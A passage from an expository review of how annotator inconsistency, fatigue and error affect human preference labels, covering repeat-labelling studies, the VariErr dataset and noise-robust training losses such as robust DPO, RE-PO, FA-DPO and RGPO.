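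Small changes in the instructions also affect agreement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a study in which ten annotators worked from different wordings of the same instructions. Rewording lowered their kappa by about 0.07, and an earlier study the paper cites found a drop from 0.81 to 0.72. A designer who rewrites the guidelines halfway through a project could therefore mistake some of the resulting disagreement for a difference in values.

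### Tired or stressed annotators

An annotator's state could also affect the labels, though the best measurements here come from a simpler task than comparing chatbot answers. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Their runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students.

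These patterns are consistent with fatigue, but the researchers didn't measure it. The later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, and the students spread their work over more days. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. A time gap doesn't change what a tweet means, so it probably reflects something else, such as how carefully the students were working. Students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute might also have been sitting together and talking, although they couldn't see each other's labels in the software. Labelling speed had no clear relationship with agreement.

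Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress changes which answers RLHF annotators reward, perhaps in favour of strong emotional reassurance. Researchers have not measured this effect. The paper uses the Bradley-Terry model but lets the reward an annotator gives each answer depend on the annotator's state. In their model, a reward model trained on everyone's labels learns an average over the states annotators were in when they worked.

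Suppose rested annotators prefer the more careful of two answers 70% of the time and exhausted ones prefer it 40% of the time. If exhausted annotators supply 80% of the labels, the careful answer gets 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40%, or 46%, of the votes. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would only make the 46% estimate more precise. More labels would help if annotators' states varied randomly around a normal one and the effects cancelled out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out predictions that would test their hypothesis, but RLHF datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what annotators read beforehand.

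### How much of the disagreement is instability?

Disagreement between people and instability within them are related by a simple formula. For a given pair of answers, let pᵢ be the probability that person i chooses answer A. If two people picked at random judge the pair, the probability that they disagree is

2 · p̄(1 − p̄) = 2 · average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + 2 · variance of pᵢ,

where p̄ is the average of pᵢ. The first term on the right is the probability that one person, asked twice, gives different answers. The second measures how much people differ in what they tend to choose. In the example with the experts, total disagreement was 28% either way, but slips put all of it in the first term and stable preferences put all of it in the second.

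To measure both terms, researchers would need several people to judge the same pairs and each person to judge some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the widely used RLHF datasets rarely include such repeats, so the figures above can only be compared across studies. The experts who judged research reports disagreed with each other 29% of the time, and the people who judged personalised answers failed to repeat their own choice 32% of the time. The studies had different participants and tasks and treated ties differently, so these figures don't rule out stable differences between people, even though they would if taken literally. If half of the 32% were only changes to a tie, the reversal rate would be 16%, which is still more than half of the experts' disagreement rate.

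On this evidence, instability probably accounts for a substantial part of the disagreement over individual chatbot answers, and perhaps most of it, though nobody has measured the share well. There are also signs of stable differences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that people still differed when they had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, but without repeated ratings, some of those differences could also reflect instability. Items on which groups of annotators hold different stable preferences could be concentrated in a small part of the data and barely affect the average.

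Stable disagreement can also include mistakes. An annotator who doesn't know what the Sieve of Eratosthenes does may prefer the same wrong answer every time. The formula would count this mistake as a stable difference between people, just as it would count a lasting preference for short answers.

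## How can data be collected so that errors and real differences can be told apart?

Suppose a company asks people to choose between two chatbot answers, X and Y, and 74% of the labels favour X. Two different populations could produce that figure. In a divided population, 80% of people prefer X, 20% prefer Y, and everyone mislabels 10% of the time, so X gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the labels. In a careless population, everyone prefers X but mislabels 26% of the time. If each person labels the pair once, the company can't tell the two populations apart however many people it hires, because each new label has a 74% chance of favouring X in either case.

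Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes the two populations. People repeat their answer if they slip both times or neither time. In the divided population, where people slip 10% of the time, the chance of a repeated answer is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. In the careless population, where they slip 26% of the time, it is 0.74² + 0.26², or 62%.

| | Divided population | Careless population |
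|---|---|---|
| Labels that favour X | 74% | 74% |
| Two different people agree | 62% | 62% |
| The same person repeats their answer | 82% | 62% |

Careless people agree with themselves no more often than with each other. In the divided population, the 20-point gap comes entirely from stable differences between people. If about 40 people answered twice, the company could usually tell which population it had.

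Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) that, in general, one forced choice per person reveals only how far the group leans towards X, while repeated choices also reveal how much stable disagreement there is. They add that people may also have no preference and guess. If everyone had no preference 52% of the time and chose X otherwise, X would again get 74% of the labels and people would again repeat themselves 62% of the time. The company would have to offer a "no preference" button to distinguish this population from the careless one.

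The company should respond differently in each case. It can average out slips by collecting more labels. If the population is divided, it may want to give the two halves different answers, and if people have no preference, it may need a better question. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule based only on single labels chose among these responses little better than chance. The rule became reliable when the data included both repeats and a "no preference" option.

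Even as a measure of slips, asking twice shows only the amount of stable disagreement, not its pattern. The divided population's figures would also fit a population in which 60% of people always choose X and the other 40% choose it about a third of the time. The calculation also depends on the second answer being independent of the first. If half the people in the careless population repeated their first answer from memory, the repeat rate would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 62%, or 81%, and the company would conclude that the population was divided.

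Asking people the same question twice exposes slips because slips vary by chance, but a systematic bias affects both answers in the same way. If the 20% who choose Y mistakenly believe that X contains an incorrect date, they will repeat their answer just as often as people who prefer Y's style.

### Repeat labels in practice

Researchers rarely collect repeat labels from the same annotator. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave the interval between labels repeated the items within the same session, when people may still remember their answers. Two compared different intervals, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

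Abercrombie and colleagues therefore had 16 online workers label 50 items in each of four tasks, then label them all again two weeks later. The workers judged whether a text was offensive, what sentiment it expressed, whether one sentence followed from another (entailment), and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything. The last column of the table shows the share of disagreement due to stable differences, which is the gap between the two agreement rates divided by the total disagreement between people.

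| Task | Two people agree | Same person repeats their label | Stable share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 68% | 74% | 19% |
| Sentiment | 64% | 69% | 15% |
| Entailment | 59% | 73% | 34% |
| Reference | 76% | 81% | 18% |
| All four | 67% | 74% | 23% |

On these figures, people's own inconsistency accounts for roughly three-quarters of the disagreement. Individual workers repeated between 68% and 82% of their labels, so a few careless workers can't explain this. Stable differences mattered more for entailment than for offensiveness, which is surprising because researchers usually consider entailment objective. But the sample was small, and the researchers picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the shares may not hold for ordinary data.

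Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to classify individual items. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective, and if they also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers labelled each item subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the agreement rates (p = 0.26). The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the test may have failed because their labels were unreliable.

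Researchers can also use repeat labels to correct the scores of a classifier, a program that predicts labels. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a person's "primary label" as the one they would give most often if they labelled the same item many times. Some datasets repeat questions as attention checks, and the researchers use these repeats to estimate how often a person's label differs from their primary one. They then remove the estimated slips and compare the classifier's predictions with each person's primary label.

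A classifier that always predicts X is 100% accurate against the majority vote and 74% accurate against the raw labels in both the divided and the careless population. Only the primary labels distinguish the two populations, giving the classifier an accuracy of 80% in the divided one and 100% in the careless one.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to programs that detect toxic comments. The usual measure is the chance that a program scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Published programs had reached 0.95. After the correction, even a hypothetical program that predicted every majority label scored only 0.73. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

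This is evidence that people have stable disagreements about toxicity, but its strength depends on the estimated slip rate. If the repeated questions came soon after the originals, people may have remembered their answers, which would make slips look rarer and stable disagreement more common. For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues infer the slip rate less directly, from the overall pattern of labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) fits a separate error rate for each emotion annotator. It uses the corrected labels only for the cautious end of a range of estimates, which seems sensible given how much the estimates depend on the correction.

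### Written reasons and a second look

Asking people for their reasons can reveal mistakes that they would repeat. If a demonstrator explains that they leave a rack empty because it is broken, the robot can check whether it is. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe asked annotators to give reasons as they labelled, so that researchers wouldn't have to guess them later. Annotators sometimes disagreed because they were judging different parts of a sentence. In about 13% of cases, they gave the same label for different reasons, which would look like simple agreement if only the labels were counted.

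Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) added a second round in which annotators judged the reasons, in *VARIERR NLI*. Their dataset, usually written VariErr, covers natural language inference, the same entailment task that Abercrombie and colleagues used. Annotators read a premise and decide whether a hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral).

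The researchers chose 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators (master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author) gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 pairs of a label and a reason. At least a month later, the same four people saw every pair for each item, including their own, with the annotators' names removed. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label, making 7,732 judgements in total.

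In one item, the premise was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text mentioned 5 or 6 cents and not $5. Two others chose neutral, and one of them explained that the text gave only the lowest price. In the second round, the first annotator rejected their own reason. This annotator might well have repeated the mistake if the researchers had only asked for a label again.

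The annotators stood by 89% of their own reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had self-identified errors. But the paper formally defines a label as an error only if everyone who gave it withdrew their reasons for it. By that definition, 129 of the 878 different labels given across the 500 items were errors, so at most 26% of the items can contain one. The 37.6% figure seems instead to count every item with at least one withdrawn reason.

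Removing errors made the remaining labels more consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa.

| Labels kept | Agreement | Different labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those whose authors stood by them | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

The rise to 0.50 is more informative than the rise to 0.69. Deleting labels that other people reject nearly always increases agreement, whether or not those labels were mistakes. But when annotators withdraw their own labels, agreement rises only if the withdrawn labels tended to differ from everyone else's.

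Even after annotators had removed the labels they recognised as their own errors, many items kept two or more labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examined the reasons annotators gave in VariErr and the 2023 dataset, and found that those who reasoned the same way were very likely to choose the same label. Much of the remaining variation therefore seems to come from annotators reading the sentences differently.

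Xu, Santosh and Plank point out that reasons don't settle every case. People may invent a reason after choosing, and someone with a false belief will find a reason based on that belief convincing both times. Inference also has clearer standards than taste, so the method may work less well for comparing chatbot answers.

### Learning from others or giving in to them

An annotator who has read three other people's reasons may withdraw a label because they have learnt something or because they feel outnumbered. Weber-Genzel and colleagues reduced social pressure by hiding names and having annotators work separately, but annotators could still see which label had the most supporting reasons.

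The paper's examples are mixed evidence. The annotator who withdrew "contradiction" in the item about prices moved towards the most popular label. Two of the other annotators accepted the withdrawn reason, but the annotator who withdrew it could not have known this.

Another premise was that students of human misery can savour the sadness of something, and the hypothesis was that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Two people chose neutral, and one chose entailment because savouring implies delight. The person who chose entailment stood by it. One of the two who had chosen neutral rejected their own reason and accepted entailment instead, which looks more like persuasion than conformity because entailment was the minority choice.

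Annotators withdrew labels with few supporters much more often than popular ones. Conformity could explain this, but so could the definition of an error, which requires every supporter of a label to withdraw their reason. If people withdrew 11% of their reasons at random, a label with one supporter would become an error 11% of the time, and a label with two only about 1% of the time.

To measure conformity, researchers could hide the other annotators' reasons for a random half of the items and compare how often annotators withdrew their labels in each half. VariErr has no such comparison, so some of its 129 errors may be defensible labels that annotators gave up too easily. But the annotators didn't always converge on one answer, since they still defended an average of 1.5 labels per item.

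### Can programs or other people find the errors?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested methods for identifying the 129 errors without asking the annotators. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The rankings were scored by average precision, which is high when the errors are near the top. A random order scores about 15%.

| Method | Average precision | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
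|---|---|---|
| Random order | 15% | 15 |
| Metadata Archaeology (automatic detector) | 18% | 18 |
| Datamaps (automatic detector) | 23% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 18% | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 46 |
| Number of 100 earlier crowd workers who chose the label | 33% | 35 |
| Number of the four annotators who chose the label | 41% | 42 |
| Number of approvals from the other annotators | 47% | 47 |

The two automatic detectors train a small language model on the labels and pick out the ones that are hard to learn. They did little better than chance, perhaps because legitimate minority labels are also hard to learn. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had an advantage over the detectors because it had access to the written reasons. It found almost as many errors among its top 100 as the human judges did, but its full ranking was worse. The best ranking, with an average precision of 50%, sorted labels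 by how many of the four annotators had chosen them and used Datamaps to break ties.

Even the human judges were poor at predicting which labels the authors would withdraw. Of the 100 labels with the fewest approvals from others, 53 still had at least one author who stood by them, so a designer who deleted all 100 would lose those 53 as well.

Researchers have since used VariErr in a competition on modelling disagreement. *Uncertain (Mis)Takes at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that tied for first in one of the VariErr evaluations. A language model wrote several explanations for each label, and the system measured how much their meanings varied. But the evaluation scored predictions of how labels vary, so it doesn't show whether newer models are better than GPT-4 at finding errors.

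### Separating items, annotators and occasions

An annotator may give a wrong label because the item is hard, because they tend to make that kind of mistake, or because they were distracted that day. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from psychological testing that adds these influences together:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of item j, ρᵢ is the general tendency of annotator i, and σᵢⱼₜ is whatever affected that annotator on occasion t. The model converts the total into a probability of error. A second version adds δᵢⱼ, annotator i's stable reading of item j, which may differ from the consensus without being a mistake.

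The researchers fitted the model to VariErr with two definitions of error. Under the first, a label was an error if it differed from the consensus, the label that received the most approvals in the second round. Under the second, a label was an error if the annotator who chose it later rejected their own reason for it. Ambiguity multiplied the odds of the first kind of error by nine, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 6% on clear items to 35% on ambiguous ones. But it lowered the odds of the second kind by about a third, and the probability fell from roughly 8% to 6%.

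Chew and colleagues infer that annotators found their own readings of ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. This may be true, but the result follows partly from how they defined ambiguity. They called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted reasons for more than one label. On a clear item, annotators had accepted reasons for only one label, so anyone who chose a different label must have rejected their own reason, making every departure from the consensus a self-rejected error. On an ambiguous item, people could depart from the consensus and stand by their choice. The researchers acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the annotations and say that it shouldn't count as a cause of error.

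The evidence about how a person's labels vary between occasions is weaker still, because no one in VariErr labeled the same item afresh. Chew and colleagues instead scored each original label in two ways, with and without considering whether its reason made sense, and treated the two scores as separate occasions. Their difference reflects the scoring rules, so it can't show how often a tired or distracted person would make mistakes.

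A third model looked at who accepted whose reasons. It divided the variation into four parts:

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge was | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pair of author and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the reason | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits a model of individual truths better than a model of a single shared truth. Individual truths should, under their formula, make the variance from authors and pairs much larger than the variance from items. But the item variance was about four times the pair variance and nearly fifty times the author variance. The results don't fit their formula for a shared truth either, because the variance from judges was even larger than the variance from items.

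The paper also treats differences between judges as evidence for individual truths, but a strict judge may read the sentences the same way as a lenient one. Strictness varied a great deal even when people judged their own work. According to the second model, a typical annotator would reject about 7% of their own reasons, a fairly lenient one 2%, and a fairly strict one 21%. The number of "errors" in VariErr therefore depends partly on which four people took part.

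Four people are also too few to measure well how much judges vary. Even if the researchers knew each judge's strictness exactly, a rough 95% interval for the variance among judges in general would extend from about 0.5 to more than 15. That variance could easily be smaller than the item variance, which was estimated from 500 items. In four of the 16 pairs, a person is judging their own reasons, so some of the pair variance may show only that people are kinder to their own work.

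Chew and colleagues recognise that these sources of disagreement can be hard to tell apart when there are few annotators, and that two people may agree consistently because they share a bad rule of thumb. The data show that some items were harder and some annotators stricter than others, but not whether the annotators had different, equally valid interpretations.

A better design would use more annotators and collect the second answers in two stages. People could first relabel some items after a few weeks without seeing any reasons, then read the other annotators' reasons and answer again. A change at the first stage would suggest a slip. If people changed their answers more often after reading the reasons than after waiting, the difference would measure the effect of the reasons, though it would include both learning and conformity.

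This would take far too long for hundreds of thousands of chatbot comparisons. VariErr took each annotator about 41 hours, which comes to roughly 20 minutes per item across all annotators. But a company could do it for a random sample and use the results to estimate how common slips and withdrawn labels are in the rest.

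## How are annotator errors modelled when language models are trained?

Few datasets for training language models contain repeated labels, so most attempts to correct annotators' mistakes rely on a statistical model of error. The simplest models give every label the same chance of being wrong. Others estimate a separate error rate for each annotator, or check each choice for signs of a known cognitive bias. When researchers introduce the errors themselves, the best of these corrections undo nearly all the damage. On ordinary labels, they usually raise the language model's score by a few points, but it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from removing mistakes, because nobody knows which labels were wrong.

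### Random flips

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the usual RLHF objective, which is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy under that objective has a simple form, from which one can read off the reward of any answer y:

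r(y) = τ · log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + constant.

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, and τ is the strength of the penalty. (Most papers call it β, but it has nothing to do with rationality.) The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when we compare two of them. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a label that ranks answer a above answer b:

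L(a, b) = −log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose τ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of a and halved that of b. The reward gap is then 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69, and the model in effect predicts that people prefer a to b 67% of the time.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, ask what happens if annotators reverse their true preference at random with a fixed probability ε. They compare two corrections. The conservative loss, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds some of the loss for the opposite label:

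conservative loss = (1 − ε) · L(a, b) + ε · L(b, a).

Their own robust loss subtracts it instead, and rescales the result:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) · L(a, b) − ε · L(b, a)] / (1 − 2ε).

The change of sign makes the two behave very differently. The table shows how strongly a single label pushes the model towards a when ε is 10%.

| Model's current probability that people prefer a | DPO | Conservative | Robust |
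|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.135 |

Under the conservative loss, training raises the model's probability for the labelled preference up to 90% and lowers it above that, so one wrong label can't push the probability close to 100%. The robust loss makes larger updates than DPO at every probability, to make up for wrong labels that move the model the other way. If nine annotators label a pair correctly and one gets it wrong, the updates add up to what ten correct labels would produce under DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this holds on average for any ε below one half.

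The company from the previous section, whose labels favour answer X over answer Y 74% of the time, shows what the correction depends on. If the model can fit this comparison freely, it will learn the following probabilities that people prefer X:

| Loss | Assumed ε of 10% | Assumed ε of 26% |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 74% |
| Conservative | 69% | 62% |
| Robust | 80% | 100% |

The true error rate was 10% in the divided population, where 80% of people preferred X, and 26% in the careless population, where everyone did. The robust loss gives the correct answer for each, but only if the developer already knows which population supplied the labels. The conservative loss protects against overconfidence but doesn't undo the flips, and in both cases its answer is further from the truth than DPO's. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is known, and in practice choose it by cross-validation, trying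 several values and checking them on held-out data. But held-out labels from the same annotators would favour X 74% of the time in either population.

Random flips also make learning slower. The bound that they prove on how far the trained model falls short of the best one is proportional to

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(d/n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. At ε = 25% the first factor is 2, so a developer needs four times as many labels for the same guarantee. At 40% it is 5, and the developer needs 25 times as many.

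### Estimating which labels are wrong

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Two annotators disagree about chatbot answers roughly as often, and some of that disagreement is stable. The method treats all disagreement as noise around a single true preference, but it estimates how likely each label is to be correct instead of applying one error rate ε to every label.

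It alternates between two steps. In the first, it computes a confidence c for every label:

c = (1 − εₖ) · p / [(1 − εₖ) · p + εₖ · (1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the language model currently gives to the labelled preference and εₖ is the error rate of annotator k. In the second, it trains the model with the loss c · L(a, b) + (1 − c) · L(b, a) and updates εₖ towards the average of 1 − c over that annotator's labels. Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation-maximisation.

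For an annotator with an estimated error rate of 10%, a label gets a confidence of 95% if the model gives the labelled preference a probability of 70%, and 16% if the model gives it a probability of 2%. In the second case, the label pushes the model with a force of 0.14, compared with 0.98 under DPO. By Cao and colleagues' formulas, the confidence stays above the model's probability as long as the annotator is right more than half the time, so the label still pushes the model toward the labelled preference, but much more weakly. This contradicts their statement that such a label reverses the direction of training.

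The language model is therefore used to judge which labels are correct while it is being trained on them. Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure finds each annotator's true error rate if the model's predictions already match the true preferences. They warn that a badly misaligned model could give high confidence to wrong labels. They tested the estimates by treating GPT-4o's labels as the truth and adding a known amount of noise. The estimated error rates closely followed the real ones.

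They also trained two language models on pairs without added errors. They scored the models with AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with reference answers and adjusts for length.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None on preferences | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with the conservative loss | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| DPO with the robust loss | 28.1% | 37.3% |
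| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

The robust loss has the stronger theoretical guarantee of the two flip corrections, but it did worse than no correction. This may be because its extra gradient terms cancel only across several labels of similar comparisons, while a large language model can fit each pair almost separately. On a single label, the robust loss keeps training the model to prefer the labelled response more strongly, however strong that preference already is.

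RE-PO's seven-point gain on Mistral depends on the initial estimate of how many labels are wrong, which was set to 10%. With an initial estimate of 1%, 25% or 45%, the score was about 31%, less than three points above DPO. Since this comparison used the same benchmark as the main results, seven points is probably an optimistic estimate of what a developer would gain on new data.

The pairs in that test came without annotator identities, so the method treated them as one person's work. On MultiPref, where it could fit an error rate to each of 227 human annotators, the win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. This is better evidence because the disagreement was real. But the win rate measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers, so it can rise because the method removed the annotators' mistakes or preferences that differ from the judge's.

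### Errors that depend on the content

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate error rate ε for each pair from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable the text is under the language model, and the reward gap implied by the model. Their method, FA-DPO, alternates between training the language model and the error model to maximise the probability of the observed labels.

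They compared it with the other losses at several levels of error. They began with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that an AI model had scored, and removed the pairs with close scores. They then chose which labels to reverse using a rule based on features like those FA-DPO uses. The table shows how often a small model, Pythia-1B, ranked new pairs correctly.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 20% | 40% |
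|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68% | 59% | 52% |
| Conservative loss | 67% | 59% | 54% |
| Robust loss | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| FA-DPO | 73% | 70% | 71% |

On a second dataset, HH Golden, where the better answer is much easier to recognise, FA-DPO was still 99% accurate with 40% of the labels reversed, while DPO fell from 99% to 59%. Larger models showed the same pattern. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79% accuracy with FA-DPO and 65% with DPO.

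FA-DPO did slightly better with 40% of the labels reversed than with 20%, which suggests it had learned the rule for reversing them. Its predicted error probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the real ones. In these tests, Xu and colleagues made the task harder by letting it use only the lengths of the answers, but a consistent rule based on simple features is still much easier to detect than a tired annotator's mistakes. The conservative and robust losses were also at a disadvantage, since they assume every label is equally likely to be wrong.

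Without artificial errors, FA-DPO lost nearly all of its advantage over DPO. On UltraFeedback, judges preferred the FA-DPO model's answers to those of the model before preference training 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for DPO. On HH Golden, the figures were 88.7% for FA-DPO and 87.0% for DPO.

In Zhang and colleagues' audit of diverging preferences, length and detail were the most common apparent cause of disagreement among annotators. An error model that learns to distrust labels based on length could therefore discard people's dislike of long answers. Xu and colleagues' test couldn't reveal this problem because it used artificial errors, made by reversing labels that were defined as correct.

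### A reliability score for each annotator

The most direct way to allow for differences between annotators is to give each person their own β in the noisy-choice formula. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this model to decide whom to ask. The learner picks the annotator whose answer should most improve its estimate of the rewards. This is often someone less reliable, because their occasional errors show how large the gap in reward is between two options. In simulations, this strategy beat always asking the most reliable person. However, Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows everyone's β in advance.

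A single value of β also can't describe a person who judges poems well and computer code badly. Liu and colleagues review versions in which β varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. They think the harder problem is deciding whether to estimate an average preference, a group's preference or an individual's, which a statistician has to do before asking how reliable annotators are.

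Companies know least about the ordinary users whom chatbots sometimes ask to choose between two answers. They can't make users repeat a label, and experts can't check every prompt. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, A and B, one of which people generally prefer. If μ is the share of the whole population's choices that favour A, a user with attentiveness η chooses A with probability

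½ + η · (μ − ½).

A user with η = 1 follows the population, and a user with η = 0 picks at random. The company can then keep only the labels of attentive users.

The choices alone can't determine both η and μ. If users pick A 60% of the time, they may all be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 100%. Cai and Li therefore propose estimating μ separately, from a few tens of expert labels. With 50 labels, an estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A user who picks A 55% of the time would have an attentiveness of 0.5 if μ is 60%, but 0.2 if it is 74%. The model also doesn't account for different tastes, so someone who carefully reads both answers and usually prefers B gets the lowest possible score.

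### Estimating the answers and the annotators together

An annotator may also make one kind of mistake and not another, such as choosing the first answer whenever they are in doubt. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that can represent this. It jointly estimates the right answers and, for each annotator, a table of how often they choose each answer when a given answer is right.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora each label five pairs of answers. X is on the left of the screen, Y is on the right, and Cora always clicks on the left.

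| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cora | Votes for X | Probability of X after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | X | X | X | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | Y | Y | X | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | Y | Y | X | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | X | Y | X | 67% | 76% |

The method first treats the share of votes for X in each pair as the probability that X is right. Over the five pairs, the probabilities add up to 3.33 for X and 1.67 for Y, so X starts with a base rate of 3.33/5, or 67%.

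It then estimates each person's error pattern. Ana chose X on pairs 1, 2 and 5, which account for 2.67 of the 3.33, so she picks X 80% of the time when X is right. By the same calculation, she picks Y 80% of the time when Y is right. Ben's figures are 60% and 100%. Cora's are 100% and 0%, so her label carries no information.

Finally, the method uses these patterns to update the probabilities. On pair 3, the weight for X is 0.67 (the base rate) × 0.2 (Ana picks Y when X is right) × 0.4 (Ben does the same) × 1 (Cora picks X), or 0.053. The weight for Y is 0.33 (the base rate) × 0.8 (Ana picks Y when Y is right) × 1 (Ben does the same) × 1 (Cora picks X), or 0.267. The probability of X is therefore 0.053/(0.053 + 0.267), or 17%, down from 33% before the round. It fell because the method now estimates that Cora picks X whichever answer is right, so her vote no longer counts.

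Pair 5 is more troubling because the probability of X has risen from 67% to 76%, even though Ana and Ben are tied without Cora's vote. The initial guess included that vote, so the method rated Ana as more accurate than Ben, and it kept doing so even after it had estimated that Cora's labels were worthless. With further rounds, the probability settles at about 83%. But any probability from 0% to 100% would fit these fifteen labels equally well, and if Cora had always clicked on the right-hand option, the method would have favoured Ben by the same margin.

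More annotators and more pairs usually resolve such ties, but the method still assumes that people make errors independently. If most annotators judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, the method will treat that as the right answer and rate the few who disagree as less reliable. It will do the same to people who disagree because they have different preferences.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, bring this method to language models under the name RGPO. It allows for ties, so each annotator has a table with three rows and three columns. RGPO discards the pairs that it estimates to be ties, takes the more probable answer as the winner in the others, and trains with DPO or a similar method. Each pair has a weight of

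½ · (tanh(1 − H) + 1),

where H measures how evenly the votes split, with reliable annotators counting for more. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. If four annotators are equally reliable, a 4–0 vote has a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote 0.59 and a 2–2 vote 0.50. The weighting is therefore mild, since an even split still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous vote.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on the helpfulness labels in MultiPref. With Llama-3-8B, the AlpacaEval score rose from 35.6% with DPO to 38.3% with RGPO, and the score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions from users, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AlpacaEval score rose by one point and the Arena-Hard score fell by one. The largest gain on MultiPref came with SimPO, a relative of DPO, whose AlpacaEval score on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 73.1% to 80.1%.

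Most of the gain with DPO on Llama came from estimating the right answers, since RGPO without the weights still scored 37.5%. However, the estimation changed which pairs were used for training as well as their labels. A simple vote produced ties on 12% of the MultiPref pairs, while RGPO produced ties on 29% and dropped them all. Dropping contested pairs might help even if the method had learnt nothing about the annotators. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the pairs about which annotators had felt least confident and training on the simple vote for the rest, which gave 36.1%. A closer comparison would have dropped the pairs with the most evenly split votes.

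The same question is more pressing for their second dataset, HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. The AlpacaEval score with DPO on Llama still rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. They found consistent differences between the positions, so a label's position may carry some information about who gave it. But if the positions don't correspond to people, the improvement can't have come from identifying reliable annotators.

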